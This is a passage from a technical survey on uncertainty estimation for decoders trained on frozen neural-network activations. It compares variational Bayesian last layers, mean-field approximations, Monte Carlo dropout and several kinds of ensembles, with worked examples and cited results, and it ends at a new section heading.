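Scaling the complexity term also changes the intervals. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, note that scaling it down is common in Bayesian deep learning. Multiplying it by a factor $\kappa$ is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power $1/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, each label counts as ten, and standard deviations shrink by a factor of about 3 in well-determined directions but stay the same in unseen ones. It is easy to make the opposite mistake in code by averaging the loss over 400 examples but adding the full complexity term, so that all 400 labels together count as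 one. Blundell and colleagues avoid this with minibatches by dividing the term among them, so that one pass through the data includes it once.

### Routes to a logistic posterior

For a logistic decoder, the average of $\log s(w^\top x)$ under a Gaussian has no closed form. Blundell and colleagues estimate its gradient by sampling. They give each weight a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\log(1+e^\rho)$, which is positive for any $\rho$. At every step they draw a standard normal number for each weight, scale it by the standard deviation and add the mean. They subtract the log prior and the log likelihood from $\log q$, all evaluated at the sampled weights, and differentiate the result with respect to $\mu$ and $\rho$. The random numbers don't depend on the parameters, so the gradient from a single draw is correct on average. The procedure works for networks of any depth and for priors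 that aren't Gaussian, but it doubles the number of parameters and its gradients are noisy.

A linear decoder doesn't need sampled noise, because its logit under a Gaussian $q$ is Gaussian with mean $m^\top x$ and variance $x^\top S x$. Each training example therefore contributes a one-dimensional integral, which standard numerical integration computes almost exactly.

The Jaakkola–Jordan bound avoids even that integral. It replaces the log-sigmoid with a quadratic that touches it at two points and lies below it everywhere else. If $z$ is the logit of the correct label, then for any positive $\xi$

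$$\log s(z) \ge \log s(\xi) + \frac{z-\xi}{2} - \frac{c(\xi)}{2}(z^2-\xi^2), \qquad c(\xi) = \frac{\tanh(\xi/2)}{2\xi}.$$

A quadratic log likelihood gives a Gaussian posterior, with precision $\lambda I + \sum_i c(\xi_i)x_ix_i^\top$. The fitting procedure alternates between computing this Gaussian and resetting each $\xi_i$ to the root mean square of example $i$'s logit under that Gaussian. In the precision, $c(\xi)$ replaces the $p(1-p)$ of the Laplace approximation. The two are equal at a logit of zero, but at a logit of 4.6, where $p = 0.99$, $c$ is about eleven times as large, so a confidently classified example adds far more precision than it does under Laplace.

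Pólya-Gamma augmentation adds an auxiliary variable $\omega_i$ for each label that makes the posterior over the weights exactly Gaussian given all the $\omega_i$. Repeatedly alternating between drawing the $\omega_i$ given the weights and drawing the weights given the $\omega_i$ produces samples from the exact posterior. The variational version treats the $\omega_i$ as independent of the weights. The average of each $\omega_i$ is then $c(\xi_i)$, which gives the Jaakkola–Jordan solution and its widths. The sampler is practical with a few hundred labels and can be used to check the faster methods.

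The table shows how much the choice matters for the ten perfectly separated labels from the Laplace calculations. It gives the mean and standard deviation of the first weight.

| Method | Mean, prior precision 1 | Standard deviation | Mean, prior precision 0.01 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.63 | 0.65 | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| Jaakkola–Jordan | 1.66 | 0.58 | 7.31 | 1.21 |
| Gaussian with the highest evidence lower bound | 1.71 | 0.66 | 9.76 | 3.75 |
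| Exact posterior | 1.71 | 0.66 | 9.76 | 5.64 |

With a prior precision of 1, the differences are small. With 0.01, the best Gaussian has the right mean, and its averaged probability at (1, 0) matches the exact value of 0.99, while Laplace gives 0.87. But the best Gaussian's standard deviation is a third too small, because a wider Gaussian would put more mass on the negative weights that the labels exclude. The Jaakkola–Jordan bound gives a standard deviation about a fifth of the exact one, so using it to correct Laplace's underconfident probabilities would make the intervals much too narrow.

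Choosing the prior precision is as hard as before. Blundell and colleagues tried fitting the prior by gradient descent along with the other parameters and got worse results. They explain that a prior has few parameters, so it adapts quickly to the poor weights at the start of training and then keeps the weights near those values. Where possible, they use cross-validation instead.

### Variational Bayesian Last Layers

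Variational Bayesian Last Layers (VBLL), the method of Harrison and colleagues, avoids both sampling and numerical integration during training. Each class $k$ has its own weight vector, with a Gaussian of mean $m_k$ and covariance $S_k$, and the classifier is a softmax over the logits. The difficult term is the average of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Since the logarithm is concave, its average is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of the exponential of a Gaussian has a closed form. An example with label $y$ therefore contributes at least

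$$m_y^\top x - \log\sum_k \exp\!\big(m_k^\top x + \tfrac12 x^\top S_k x\big).$$

Harrison and colleagues also allow for noise in the logits, which adds to the variance inside the exponential. When the features are frozen, they suggest initializing the means from a last layer trained in the usual way. Minibatch gradient descent then adjusts the means and covariances together, and predictions average the softmax over sampled logits.

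The covariance of each class's weights can be dense or diagonal, and both versions treat the weights of different classes as independent. Computation per class is proportional to $d^2$ for a dense covariance and to $d$ for a diagonal one. The program stores a dense covariance as a triangular matrix multiplied by its transpose, which keeps the covariance valid throughout training. At $d = 4{,}096$, the triangular matrix has 8.4 million entries per class.

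The bound is looser than the evidence lower bound itself, as Harrison and colleagues point out, and they accept this for the sake of a simple algorithm although tighter bounds exist. The effect on the intervals follows from setting the derivative with respect to $S_k$ to zero:

$$S_k^{-1} = \lambda_w I + \sum_i \tilde p_{ik}\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

Here $\lambda_w$ is the prior precision of each class's weights and $\tilde p_{ik}$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ with the half-variances added to the logits. An example that the decoder classifies with near certainty adds its full $x_ix_i^\top$ to the precision of its class's weights, whereas under Laplace it adds almost nothing.

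Suppose the ten separated labels are five of each kind, and a two-class VBLL without logit noise has $\lambda_w = 2\lambda$, so that the difference between the two weight vectors has prior precision $\lambda$. The probabilities for each class sum to 5 over the ten examples, however confident the decoder is. Along the direction that the labels cover, the difference therefore has posterior precision $\lambda + 2.5$, which is what Laplace would give if every example had a probability of 0.5. Its mean equals the Laplace mean. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the first weight only from 0.53 to 0.63, although the exact value at $\lambda = 0.01$ is 5.64. The standard deviation of the unseen second weight rises from 1 to 10.

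Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, measured how loose the bound is in practice. They fine-tuned Llama models together with a dense-covariance VBLL and compared the bound with an estimate from 50 samples. The gap fell from 8.27 to less than 0.35 within 50 training steps and stayed stable over the 400 steps measured. They conclude that the bound is tight enough to replace the true objective. But training can close the gap by shrinking the covariance, since the bound is exact when the variance is zero. In the ten-label example at $\lambda = 0.01$, the gap at the VBLL solution is only about 0.1 per example, but the standard deviation is a ninth of what it should be.

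Another of their results fits this explanation. When they replaced the learned covariance with a Laplace covariance computed at the same mean, the expected calibration error of their Llama-3.1-8B model fell from 8.2% to 3.9% on WinoGrande-Small, a set of common-sense questions. It also fell on the other five datasets used for training. We can't tell from the calibration error whether the learned covariance was too narrow or too wide, but the bound makes too narrow more likely.

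Harrison and colleagues trained VBLL on frozen features from image classifiers and compared it with last-layer Laplace. Laplace had the lower negative log-likelihood with ten classes (0.133 against 0.176), but VBLL had the lower one with a hundred (0.83 against 1.05). They also trained VBLL to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the final-layer activations of OPT-175B, a large language model, using between 10 and 25,000 labels. When labels were few, VBLL had clearly better likelihood and calibration than a small neural network. The two decoders differ in architecture as well as in how they treat uncertainty, so this comparison can't show how much the posterior contributed.

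"Variational Bayesian Last Layers" reports that stochastic gradient descent with momentum and AdamW both trained VBLL models successfully but produced different uncertainty far from the data. For a decoder with frozen features and a full Gaussian posterior, the optimal posterior in unseen directions is the prior, whichever optimiser is used. If the trained covariance differs from the prior's in those directions, the difference reflects where training started and when it stopped.

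Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* that VBLL can express uncertainty only about boundaries that are linear in the features, so it can't forecast uncertainty properly where data are sparse. They propose a Bayesian layer with a nonlinearity instead. Any posterior over the weights of a linear activation decoder would have the same restriction, because the decoder itself is linear.

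### Treating the weights as independent

The diagonal option in VBLL and the Gaussians of Blundell and colleagues are mean-field approximations, which treat every weight as independent of the others. With a Gaussian posterior one can work out the resulting error exactly. Let the posterior have mean $\hat w$ and precision matrix $\Lambda$, and let $q$ have mean $m$ and a separate variance $s_j$ for each weight. Up to a constant, the KL divergence is

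$$\tfrac12(m-\hat w)^\top\Lambda(m-\hat w) + \tfrac12\sum_j\big(\Lambda_{jj}s_j - \log s_j\big).$$

The minimum is at $m = \hat w$ and $s_j = 1/\Lambda_{jj}$. The mean is correct, so the plug-in predictions are too. The variance $1/\Lambda_{jj}$ is what weight $j$ would have if all the other weights were known. The correct variance, $(\Lambda^{-1})_{jj}$, allows for their uncertainty and is never smaller. For a Gaussian posterior, this solution is the same as the diagonal Laplace approximation.

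An interval for a logit can nevertheless be too wide. Take a regression decoder with two features, each with variance 1, that have a correlation of 0.95. The label noise also has variance 1 and the prior is negligible. After $n$ labels the precision matrix is

$$\Lambda = n\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.95\\ 0.95 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The posterior precision matrix has eigenvalues $1.95n$ along (1, 1) and $0.05n$ along (1, −1). The exact logit variance is therefore $2/(1.95n)$, or about $1.03/n$, at the input (1, 1), and $2/(0.05n) = 40/n$ at (1, −1). The mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of $1/n$, so its logit variance is $2/n$ at both inputs. With 400 labels, the exact standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.32, and the mean-field value is 0.07. The mean-field interval is somewhat too wide for an input that follows the usual correlation, and less than a quarter of the right width for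 one that breaks it.

A test on inputs like the training data would not reveal the problem, because the exact logit variance averaged over inputs with the training correlation is $2/n$, the same as the mean-field value. The mean-field approximation overestimates the variance for the many inputs near the line along (1, 1) and underestimates it for the few far from that line, and these errors cancel in the average. Under distribution shift, inputs far from the line may become common, and the decoder's intervals are then too narrow.

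The approximation is much worse when there are fewer labels than dimensions, because the features must then be linearly dependent in the training data. Suppose there are 400 labels and 4,096 standardised dimensions, and the noise variance and prior precision are both 1. The squared values in each dimension sum to 400, so every weight gets a mean-field variance of 1/401. The logit variance is therefore the squared length of the input divided by 401, whatever its direction. For a typical squared length of 4,096, that is 10.2. The exact variance is below 1 at each training example, and 4,096 at an input of the same length that is orthogonal to all of them. A mean-field decoder therefore gives equally wide intervals to a sentence it was trained on and a sentence unlike any in its training set, which is too wide for the first and too narrow for the second.

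A dense covariance removes the error, but so does a change of basis, which takes much less computation. Rotating the activations onto the principal axes of $X^\top X$ makes the ridge precision diagonal, so the mean-field approximation is exact. In the two-feature example, the new features are the normalised sum and difference of the original ones, with weight variances of $1/(1.95n)$ and $1/(0.05n)$. For a logistic decoder, some correlation remains because each example is weighted by $p(1-p)$, which gives the weighted matrix slightly different axes.

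The rotation must keep the axes that have no training data. One can fit a dense posterior in the 400 directions that the labelled activations span, then add to the predictive variance $1/\lambda$ times the squared length of the new input's component outside that span. Rescaling the rotated features to equal variance would change the effective prior, and therefore the interval widths where there are few labels.

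### Dropout on a decoder's inputs

Dropout sets each input of a layer to zero with probability $p$, independently for each input and each example, and usually divides the remaining inputs by $1-p$ to preserve the average. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and measures the spread of the outputs over repeated runs.

A linear decoder with dropout on its inputs needs no repeated runs. For an activation $a$, the logit is $\sum_i w_ia_ib_i/(1-p)$, where $b_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Each $b_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$ and they are independent, so

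$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2a_i^2 .$$

In this formula, the variance at fixed weights doesn't depend on the number of labels or the covariance of the training activations. A direction with zero weight contributes nothing to the variance, even if the weight is zero only because no training example had any activation along that direction.

In the ten-label example with prior precision 1, the fitted weights are 1.63 and 0. With these weights held fixed and $p = 0.1$, the dropout standard deviation is 0.54 at both (1, 0) and (1, 3). The Laplace value is close to this at (1, 0), where it is 0.65, but is 3.07 at (1, 3). The dropout logit isn't approximately Gaussian, since it is 0 in a tenth of the runs and 1.81 in the rest. The average probability is 0.82 at both inputs. With 1,000 labels of the same two kinds, the Laplace standard deviation falls to 0.40, while the dropout standard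 deviation grows with the fitted weight to 1.75, so under dropout the additional labels make the decoder look less certain.

The variance also depends on how many coordinates contribute to the logit. A logit of 2 split equally among four coordinates has a dropout standard deviation of 0.33 at $p = 0.1$. If it is split equally among all 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation is 0.01. Rotating the activation space can turn one case into the other without changing the plug-in prediction or the information in the labels. Because the coordinates drop out independently, the method also has the same limitation as a mean-field approximation, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1) equal variances in the two-feature example.

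### The dispute over dropout's Bayesian reading

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argue that training a network with dropout is approximate Bayesian inference. Their variational family is the set of distributions that dropout generates, in which each column of a weight matrix equals a fixed column with probability $p$ and is zero otherwise. They estimate the expected log likelihood in the evidence lower bound with one random mask per example, as dropout training does, and approximate the KL term by a penalty on the squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay. Minimising the dropout loss then approximately maximises the bound for a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that places a prior directly on functions. The argument covers networks of any depth, as long as dropout comes before every layer of weights.

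For regression, the predictive variance is the variance across runs plus a term $1/\tau$ for noise in the labels. Here $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the number of labels times the weight decay, so doubling the labels while keeping the weight decay and the prior the same doubles this noise term. For classification, $\tau$ is set to 1.

For a linear decoder, the argument requires a loose sense of "approximation". With dropout on the decoder's inputs, the approximate posterior allows each weight only two values, zero and $w_i/(1-p)$. Training changes the second value but not the probability of either, because the experimenter fixed $p$ beforehand. Optimizing the bound therefore sets the distribution's location, but its width relative to the weight depends only on the experimenter's choice of $p$.

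In 2016, Ian Osband raised the main objection to using dropout to estimate uncertainty, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer state it as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the training objective is an average loss plus a fixed regulariser, duplicating the whole dataset changes neither the optimum nor the dropout distribution around it. An agent's dropout uncertainty is therefore the same whether it has seen a set of data once or a thousand times, whereas a posterior should narrow. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived" but consider the problem serious for an agent that must decide what to explore.

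One could reply that Gal and Ghahramani's weight decay is supposed to weaken as data accumulate, so the regulariser isn't fixed. That changes the weights, but it doesn't make the spread vanish. For squared loss, averaging over the masks adds

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\sum_i a_{ij}^2$$

to the sum of squared errors. This penalty grows with the number of labels as fast as the errors do, so more labels never outweigh it. Consider a single feature with variance 1, a true weight of 1 and no weight decay at all. With unlimited data, dropout at $p = 0.1$ gives a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3 at an activation of 1. After 10,000 labels with noise variance 1, the standard deviation of the ordinary regression posterior is 0.01.

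The usual remedy is to tune the dropout rate $p$. Matching Laplace at (1, 0) in the ten-label example would require $p = 0.14$, falling to 0.006 with 1,000 labels. Tuning on held-out labels could move $p$ toward these values. Concrete dropout automates the search by replacing the on/off mask with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. Osband and colleagues grant that this improves the variational approximation asymptotically, but note that it doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation converges or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference. In a linear decoder, a single rate multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor, so tuning it can't widen the interval at (1, 3) relative to the one at (1, 0). Separate rates for each coordinate would not help either, because a zero weight stays zero when multiplied by any finite factor.

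A decoder with a hidden layer avoids part of this problem. If dropout acts on the hidden units, the logit variance is $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k v_k^2h_k(a)^2$, where $h_k(a)$ is the output of unit $k$ and $v_k$ its outgoing weight. An unfamiliar activation can drive hidden units to values they never reached in training, and any such unit with a nonzero outgoing weight then widens the interval. The output of a ReLU unit, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, can grow without limit, and so can the dropout variance, whereas the output of a tanh unit never exceeds 1 in absolute value, which limits the variance.

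Gal and Ghahramani fitted deep networks to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated beyond them. For the ReLU network, they plotted a band of two standard deviations, which widened away from the data. For the tanh network, they had to plot eight standard deviations to make the band visible. Both networks were trained on the same measurements, so the difference in width came from the architecture.

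## How ensembles of decoders set their intervals

The spread of an ensemble's logits depends on what differs between its members, usually the random seed, the sample of labels or the draw from the prior. In a linear decoder, the seed has no effect once training has converged, and resampling the labels has none along directions without training activations. Giving each member its own draw from the prior widens the interval in those directions, and for ridge regression it reproduces the exact posterior.

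### Different seeds

A deep ensemble is a set of complete neural networks with the same architecture and training data but different initial weights and data order. These differences usually lead the networks to different minima of the loss, and each network also learns its own features. The networks agree near the training data, where the loss constrains them, but can respond very differently to an unfamiliar input. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) describe the networks as approximate samples from the weight posterior.

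Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much of the disagreement between networks comes from their random seeds. They resampled the training data several times, trained networks with several seeds on each resample, and divided the epistemic part of the entropy into two components. The resampling component measures how much the average prediction changes between resamples, and the seed component measures how much predictions differ between seeds within a resample. The resampling component was about 0.21 times the seed component for a network trained from scratch on 50,000 photographs, and between 0.42 and 0.55 times on three other tasks. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on the full data, recovered 83% to 94% of the seed component. Jain and Bates suggest that training more networks may therefore reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data.

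This advice fails for a linear decoder because the seed component is zero. The penalised logistic loss is strictly convex, so training reaches the same minimum from every seed. The members of a fully trained seed ensemble therefore make the same prediction on every input, even one unlike the training data, and the interval has zero width.

In practice training stops early, and some spread remains. Along a direction $u$ without training activations, only the penalty changes the weights. After $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$,

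$$u^\top w_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,u^\top w_0 ,$$

where $w_0$ holds the initial weights. The remaining spread is therefore the initial spread, shrunk by an amount that depends on how long training lasted. The software library PyTorch by default draws initial weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$. At an input with squared length 4,096 that is orthogonal to all the training activations, a 4,096-dimensional decoder then starts with a logit standard deviation of 0.58, and training can only reduce it. With a prior precision of 1, the posterior standard deviation at the same input is 64.

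Mühlematter and colleagues trained a seed ensemble of this kind as a baseline. Its 16 linear heads sorted photographs into 100 classes using the frozen features of a vision transformer. The heads differed only in their initial weights, which were drawn with a standard deviation of 0.01. The ensemble reached an accuracy of 73.4% and an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 79.8% and 0.100 for 16 networks trained in full. We can't infer much about the heads' disagreement from the calibration result, because the comparison doesn't include a single head on the same frozen features. The researchers think the heads probably converged to similar solutions. Weight decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights by only about 1% over the whole run, so wherever the images hardly constrained the weights, any remaining differences came from the initial draws.

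In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) trained 32 linear heads on the frozen features of two image classifiers. The average absolute cosine between the weight vectors of two heads was 0.96 in both cases. The convexity of the loss is enough to explain this result. Gillis and Spadon attribute such similarity to the gradient that the heads share through the network beneath them, but that network was frozen in these experiments, so no gradient reached it.

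### Hidden layers and attention

A decoder with a hidden layer has a non-convex loss, so the trained decoder depends on the seed. For one task, Jain and Bates trained small two-layer networks on 2,048-dimensional features from a frozen image model, using 900 photographs of skin lesions. The resampling component was 0.55 times the seed component, so seeds accounted for roughly two thirds of the total disagreement, and a seed ensemble would miss the other third.

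An attention decoder uses one learned vector to weight the tokens and another to read the property from the weighted average. Its loss is convex in the second vector if the first is fixed, but not in both together. Training with two different random seeds can therefore produce decoders that rely on different tokens.

Even so, seeds add no disagreement along directions that are absent from the training data. At any point where training with an L2 penalty has converged, the first-layer weights of hidden unit $k$ satisfy

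$$\lambda w_k = -\sum_i \delta_{ik}\,x_i ,$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to the unit's input. The weights are a combination of training activations, so the unit ignores any part of a new input that is orthogonal to all of them. The same holds for both vectors of an attention decoder, with token activations in place of $x_i$. If an ensemble of such decoders does widen along unseen directions, the extra width comes from initial weights that training did not remove.

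### Resampling the labels

A bootstrap ensemble imitates the collection of new data by resampling the existing data. With 400 labelled activations, each resample consists of 400 random draws with replacement, and a decoder is fitted to it with the usual penalty. Repeating this, say, 1,000 times gives 1,000 decoders, and the interval for a new input runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of their logits. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples on average, so the interval's width shows how much the prediction depends on particular labels. Jain and Bates use a smoother version that gives every example a random positive weight, so a neural network trains on all the data each time.

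Bootstrap ensembles work well with many labels and few weights. In a simulation with a two-parameter logistic regression, Jain and Bates found that 100 bootstrap fits looked much like 100 draws from the exact posterior. They also prove that the bootstrap and Bayesian measures of epistemic uncertainty converge as the number of labels grows, if the model is correct and the data identify its parameters. They warn that the connection may be weaker when data are scarce. If a decoder has fewer labels than dimensions, the data do not identify its weights, so the proof does not apply.

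In the ten-label example from the Laplace calculations, every resample gives the same decoder. The two kinds of data point, (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label 0, contribute the same term, $-\log s(w_1)$, to the loss, so any mix of ten gives a first weight of 1.63 and a second weight of 0. The bootstrap interval therefore has zero width at both (1, 0) and (1, 3). The zero width at (1, 0) comes from the symmetry of the data, and real labels would produce some spread there, but no resample can produce a nonzero second weight.

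The reason applies to every penalised logistic decoder. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\lambda\hat w = \sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,x_i ,$$

so the fitted weights are a combination of the activations in the resample, all of which come from the original sample. With 400 labels and 4,096 dimensions, a bootstrap ensemble has zero variance in at least 3,696 directions, whereas the posterior keeps the full prior variance there.

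The bootstrap estimates how much the fitted decoder would change with new data, rather than how far it is from the truth. Even by that standard, a width of zero can be too small, because a fresh sample of 400 statements would usually span different directions from the first, and the fitted weights would change along them. Zero is correct for directions along which no statement in the whole population varies, since new labels would leave those weights at zero. The bootstrap widths also become unreliable within the sampled directions when n is comparable to d. Wang and colleagues nevertheless used bootstrap ensembles of linear probes as a baseline for their Gaussian process probe.

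### Giving each member its own prior draw

To get disagreement in unseen directions, one can pull each member towards a different random point instead of zero. For ridge regression, member $k$ draws a weight vector $w_k^0$ from the prior and a noise term $\varepsilon_{ki}$ with variance $\sigma^2$ for each label. It then minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i+\varepsilon_{ki}-w^\top x_i\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_k^0\rVert^2 .$$

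The solution is $w_k = \Sigma\big(X^\top(y+\varepsilon_k)/\sigma^2+\lambda w_k^0\big)$, where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance. Its average over the random draws is the ordinary ridge solution, and its covariance is

$$\Sigma\Big(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\lambda I\Big)\Sigma=\Sigma ,$$

because the expression in brackets is the inverse of $\Sigma$. Each member is therefore an exact sample from the posterior.

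In this calculation, the label noise contributes the term $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ and the prior draws contribute $\lambda I$. The members would be identical along unseen directions without the prior draws, as in a bootstrap, and would vary too little along well-covered directions without the label noise. For example, if the labels contribute a precision of 10 in some direction and the prior contributes 1, the correct variance is 1/11, but the ensemble's variance without label noise is only 1/121.

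Matthews and colleagues (2017) call a version of this method "sample-then-optimise". They show that, for noise-free regression, drawing initial weights from the prior and running gradient descent on the squared loss gives a posterior sample. This works without an explicit penalty because training leaves the unseen directions at their initial values. An unpenalised seed ensemble therefore has a Bayesian interpretation in this setting, with a prior determined by the scale of the initial weights. At d = 4,096, PyTorch's default initialisation corresponds to a prior precision of about 12,300. Pearce and colleagues (2020) pull each member of a neural network ensemble towards its own prior draw, but the method is only approximate for these networks.

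The loss for a logistic decoder can be written as $\log(1+e^z)-yz$, which stays convex when $y$ is not 0 or 1, so one can still add noise to the labels. If the noise on example $i$'s label has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, with $p_i$ taken from the ordinary fit, the members have the Laplace covariance to first order. Their distribution still differs from the Laplace approximation because the loss is not quadratic. The table gives the standard deviation of the logit for the ten-label example.

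| Method | (1, 0), prior precision 1 | (1, 3), prior precision 1 | (1, 0), prior precision 0.01 | (1, 3), prior precision 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.66 | 3.07 | 5.6 | 30.5 |
| Laplace | 0.65 | 3.07 | 4.0 | 30.3 |
| Seed or bootstrap ensemble | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior draws and noisy labels | 0.70 | 3.08 | 13 | 33 |

With a prior precision $\lambda$ of 1, the randomised ensemble's intervals are close to exact. With $\lambda = 0.01$, its interval at (1, 0) is more than twice as wide as it should be, because the penalty is so weak that a little label noise can push a member's first weight to 20 or more. In the unseen direction, its variance equals the prior variance at any precision, so the ensemble depends on the choice of $\lambda$ as much as Laplace does.

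The number of members also affects how accurate the intervals are. If the posterior is Gaussian and an ensemble has ten exact samples from it, the estimated standard deviation at an input will fall between 0.55 and 1.45 times the true value 95% of the time. Fitting hundreds of linear decoders takes little compute, but for ridge regression the formula for $\Sigma$ gives the standard deviation without any sampling.

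### Forcing the heads to disagree

Several researchers have tried to restore disagreement by adding a term to the loss that rewards it. Gillis and Spadon compare two such terms. The first penalises the squared cosine between the weight vectors of different heads, which pushes them towards orthogonality. It raised the average diversity of the weights, measured as one minus the absolute cosine, from 0.04 to more than 0.97 on the same two classifiers. The predictions changed much less. With ten heads on the weaker classifier, the variance of the predicted probabilities between heads was about 0.00005, compared with 0.022 for a deep ensemble of ten networks.

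Requiring heads to be orthogonal can widen the interval in an unseen direction as labels are added, even though none of the labels carries any information about that direction. In the ten-label example, suppose two heads both keep the fitted first weight of 1.63. They can be orthogonal only if their second weights have opposite signs, for example 1.63 and −1.63. The heads then agree at (1, 0), but at (1, 3) their logits are 4.9 above and below their mean. With 1,000 labels the first weight is 5.25, so second weights of ±5.25 would raise this difference to 15.8.

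The second term, which defines the covariance ensemble, acts on activations instead of weights. Each head maps the frozen features to a short vector and computes its logits from that vector. The penalty is the squared difference between the covariance matrix of all the heads' vectors and the identity matrix, so it is smallest when the vectors are uncorrelated across the training data. With ten heads on the weaker classifier, the penalty raised the prediction variance about 170-fold, to 0.0093, and lowered the expected calibration error from 0.135 to 0.090, compared with 0.035 for the deep ensemble.

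More disagreement did not always help detect unfamiliar images. On that same classifier, AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.591 for related classes and from 0.679 to 0.605 for photographs of house numbers. On features from a stronger classifier, a ResNet-18, replacing 32 orthogonal heads with 32 covariance heads raised AUROC from 0.843 to 0.858 for similar images and from 0.892 to 0.912 for very different ones. But the original classifier's highest class probability did about as well without an ensemble (0.859 and 0.909). The only language test used frozen features from DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts by topic. Covariance heads were worse than orthogonal heads at detecting related topics (0.752 against 0.773) and about equal on documents with shuffled words.

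In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) train ensemble members to disagree on blurred images. They classify satellite images with spiking networks, whose units communicate through on/off pulses, and attach five heads with a hidden layer to each frozen network. The heads learn the correct labels for clean images. Each training image has a 30% chance of being blurred, and if it is, the loss ignores its label and rewards the heads for giving different predictions. The researchers chose blur because it left the overall layout visible but made five independently trained networks disagree strongly.

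They combined the heads on three frozen networks and used mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, to detect images from other datasets. For a transformer-based network, the disagreement term raised AUROC by 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points on four test sets, compared with heads trained only on the labels. For a convolutional network, the gain was 0.4 to 1.3 points. The false-positive rate did not always improve, and for the convolutional network it rose from 36.0% to 39.5% on one test set. With a single frozen network, the AUROC of the five heads was at most 1.7 points higher than that of last-layer Laplace, which needs neither blurred images nor a disagreement term.

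Like other detection scores, these can't show whether the intervals have the right width. A derivation by Jain and Bates implies that, for a logistic decoder with many labels, mutual information is approximately $p(1-p)v/2$, where $v$ is the logit variance. Two inputs with the same logit interval, one with a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.99, can therefore have scores that differ by a factor of about 25.

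There is also no theoretical reason to expect correct coverage. In both methods, the experimenter sets the strength of the disagreement term by hand, and both terms in the loss are averages over examples, so duplicating every example leaves the best heads unchanged. Osband and colleagues raised the same objection to dropout. Anumasa and colleagues' objective also rewards heads for contradicting each other on blurred images whose class is still obvious. When the strength of Gillis and Spadon's covariance penalty was held fixed, the heads' prediction variance was about twice that of a deep ensemble on handwritten digits but less than half on photographs.

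A Bayesian interval in an unseen direction also depends on a constant chosen by hand, the prior precision. But this constant expresses an assumption about how large the decoder's weights are likely to be, which one could check against decoders trained on related properties with plentiful labels. A weight posterior also narrows as independent labels accumulate, in the directions they cover. Tuning either the disagreement term or the prior precision on held-out labels would set the interval's width only for familiar inputs.

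### Members that read different layers

Linear decoders give different predictions without added randomness if they read different activations. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, combined such decoders to detect wrong answers from models that answer questions about images. They fitted a penalised logistic decoder to each layer and to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. For Llama-3.2-11B, this gave 40 layer decoders and 1,280 head decoders. They used part of the validation data to keep the best decoders and a second part to select up to ten of those, then fitted a logistic regression to combine the outputs.

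On a benchmark of 3,874 questions, combining head decoders for Llama raised AUROC from 0.787 for the best single decoder to 0.843. A single decoder trained on the joined activations reached 0.795. Combining layer decoders raised AUROC only from 0.857 for the best single layer to 0.860, which suggests that the layers carried largely the same information. In both cases, averaging the outputs did about as well as the final regression.

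Miyazato and colleagues use the ensemble to improve the prediction, not to produce intervals. If one treated the spread of such decoders as an interval, it would mainly measure how much the prediction depends on the choice of layer. This is a real source of uncertainty, but more labels don't remove it. With unlimited data, each decoder converges to the best linear fit for its own activations, and two layers can have different best fits. The interval would then have a positive width even though every decoder's weights were known exactly.

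The spread can also be too small when labels are few, because all the decoders learn from the same labels. In this study another language model judged whether each answer was correct, and its systematic errors would have biased every decoder the same way. An unrepresentative set of questions would have the same effect. Each decoder also has zero weight along directions absent from its own training activations, so a new kind of question that changed the activations at every layer only along such directions would not make the decoders disagree more.

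Giving each member a posterior over its weights would fill part of this gap. If the members count equally, the total logit variance is the average of their individual variances plus the variance of their means. Two decoders that read different layers, with mean logits of 1 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1 each, would have a combined variance of 2, half from uncertainty about the weights and half from the choice of layer. More labels would shrink the weight uncertainty, while the variance from the choice of layer would settle at a value set by the remaining difference between the two best fits.

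## Statistical theory for decoders with few labels per dimension

The textbook guarantees for logistic regression, like MacKay's argument for the Gaussian approximation, assume a fixed number of weights and a growing number of labels. In newer theory, n and d grow together at a fixed label ratio. Errors that vanish in the textbook case then converge to positive values that can be calculated. Most of these calculations assume Gaussian inputs and a correct model.

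### When the labels are separable

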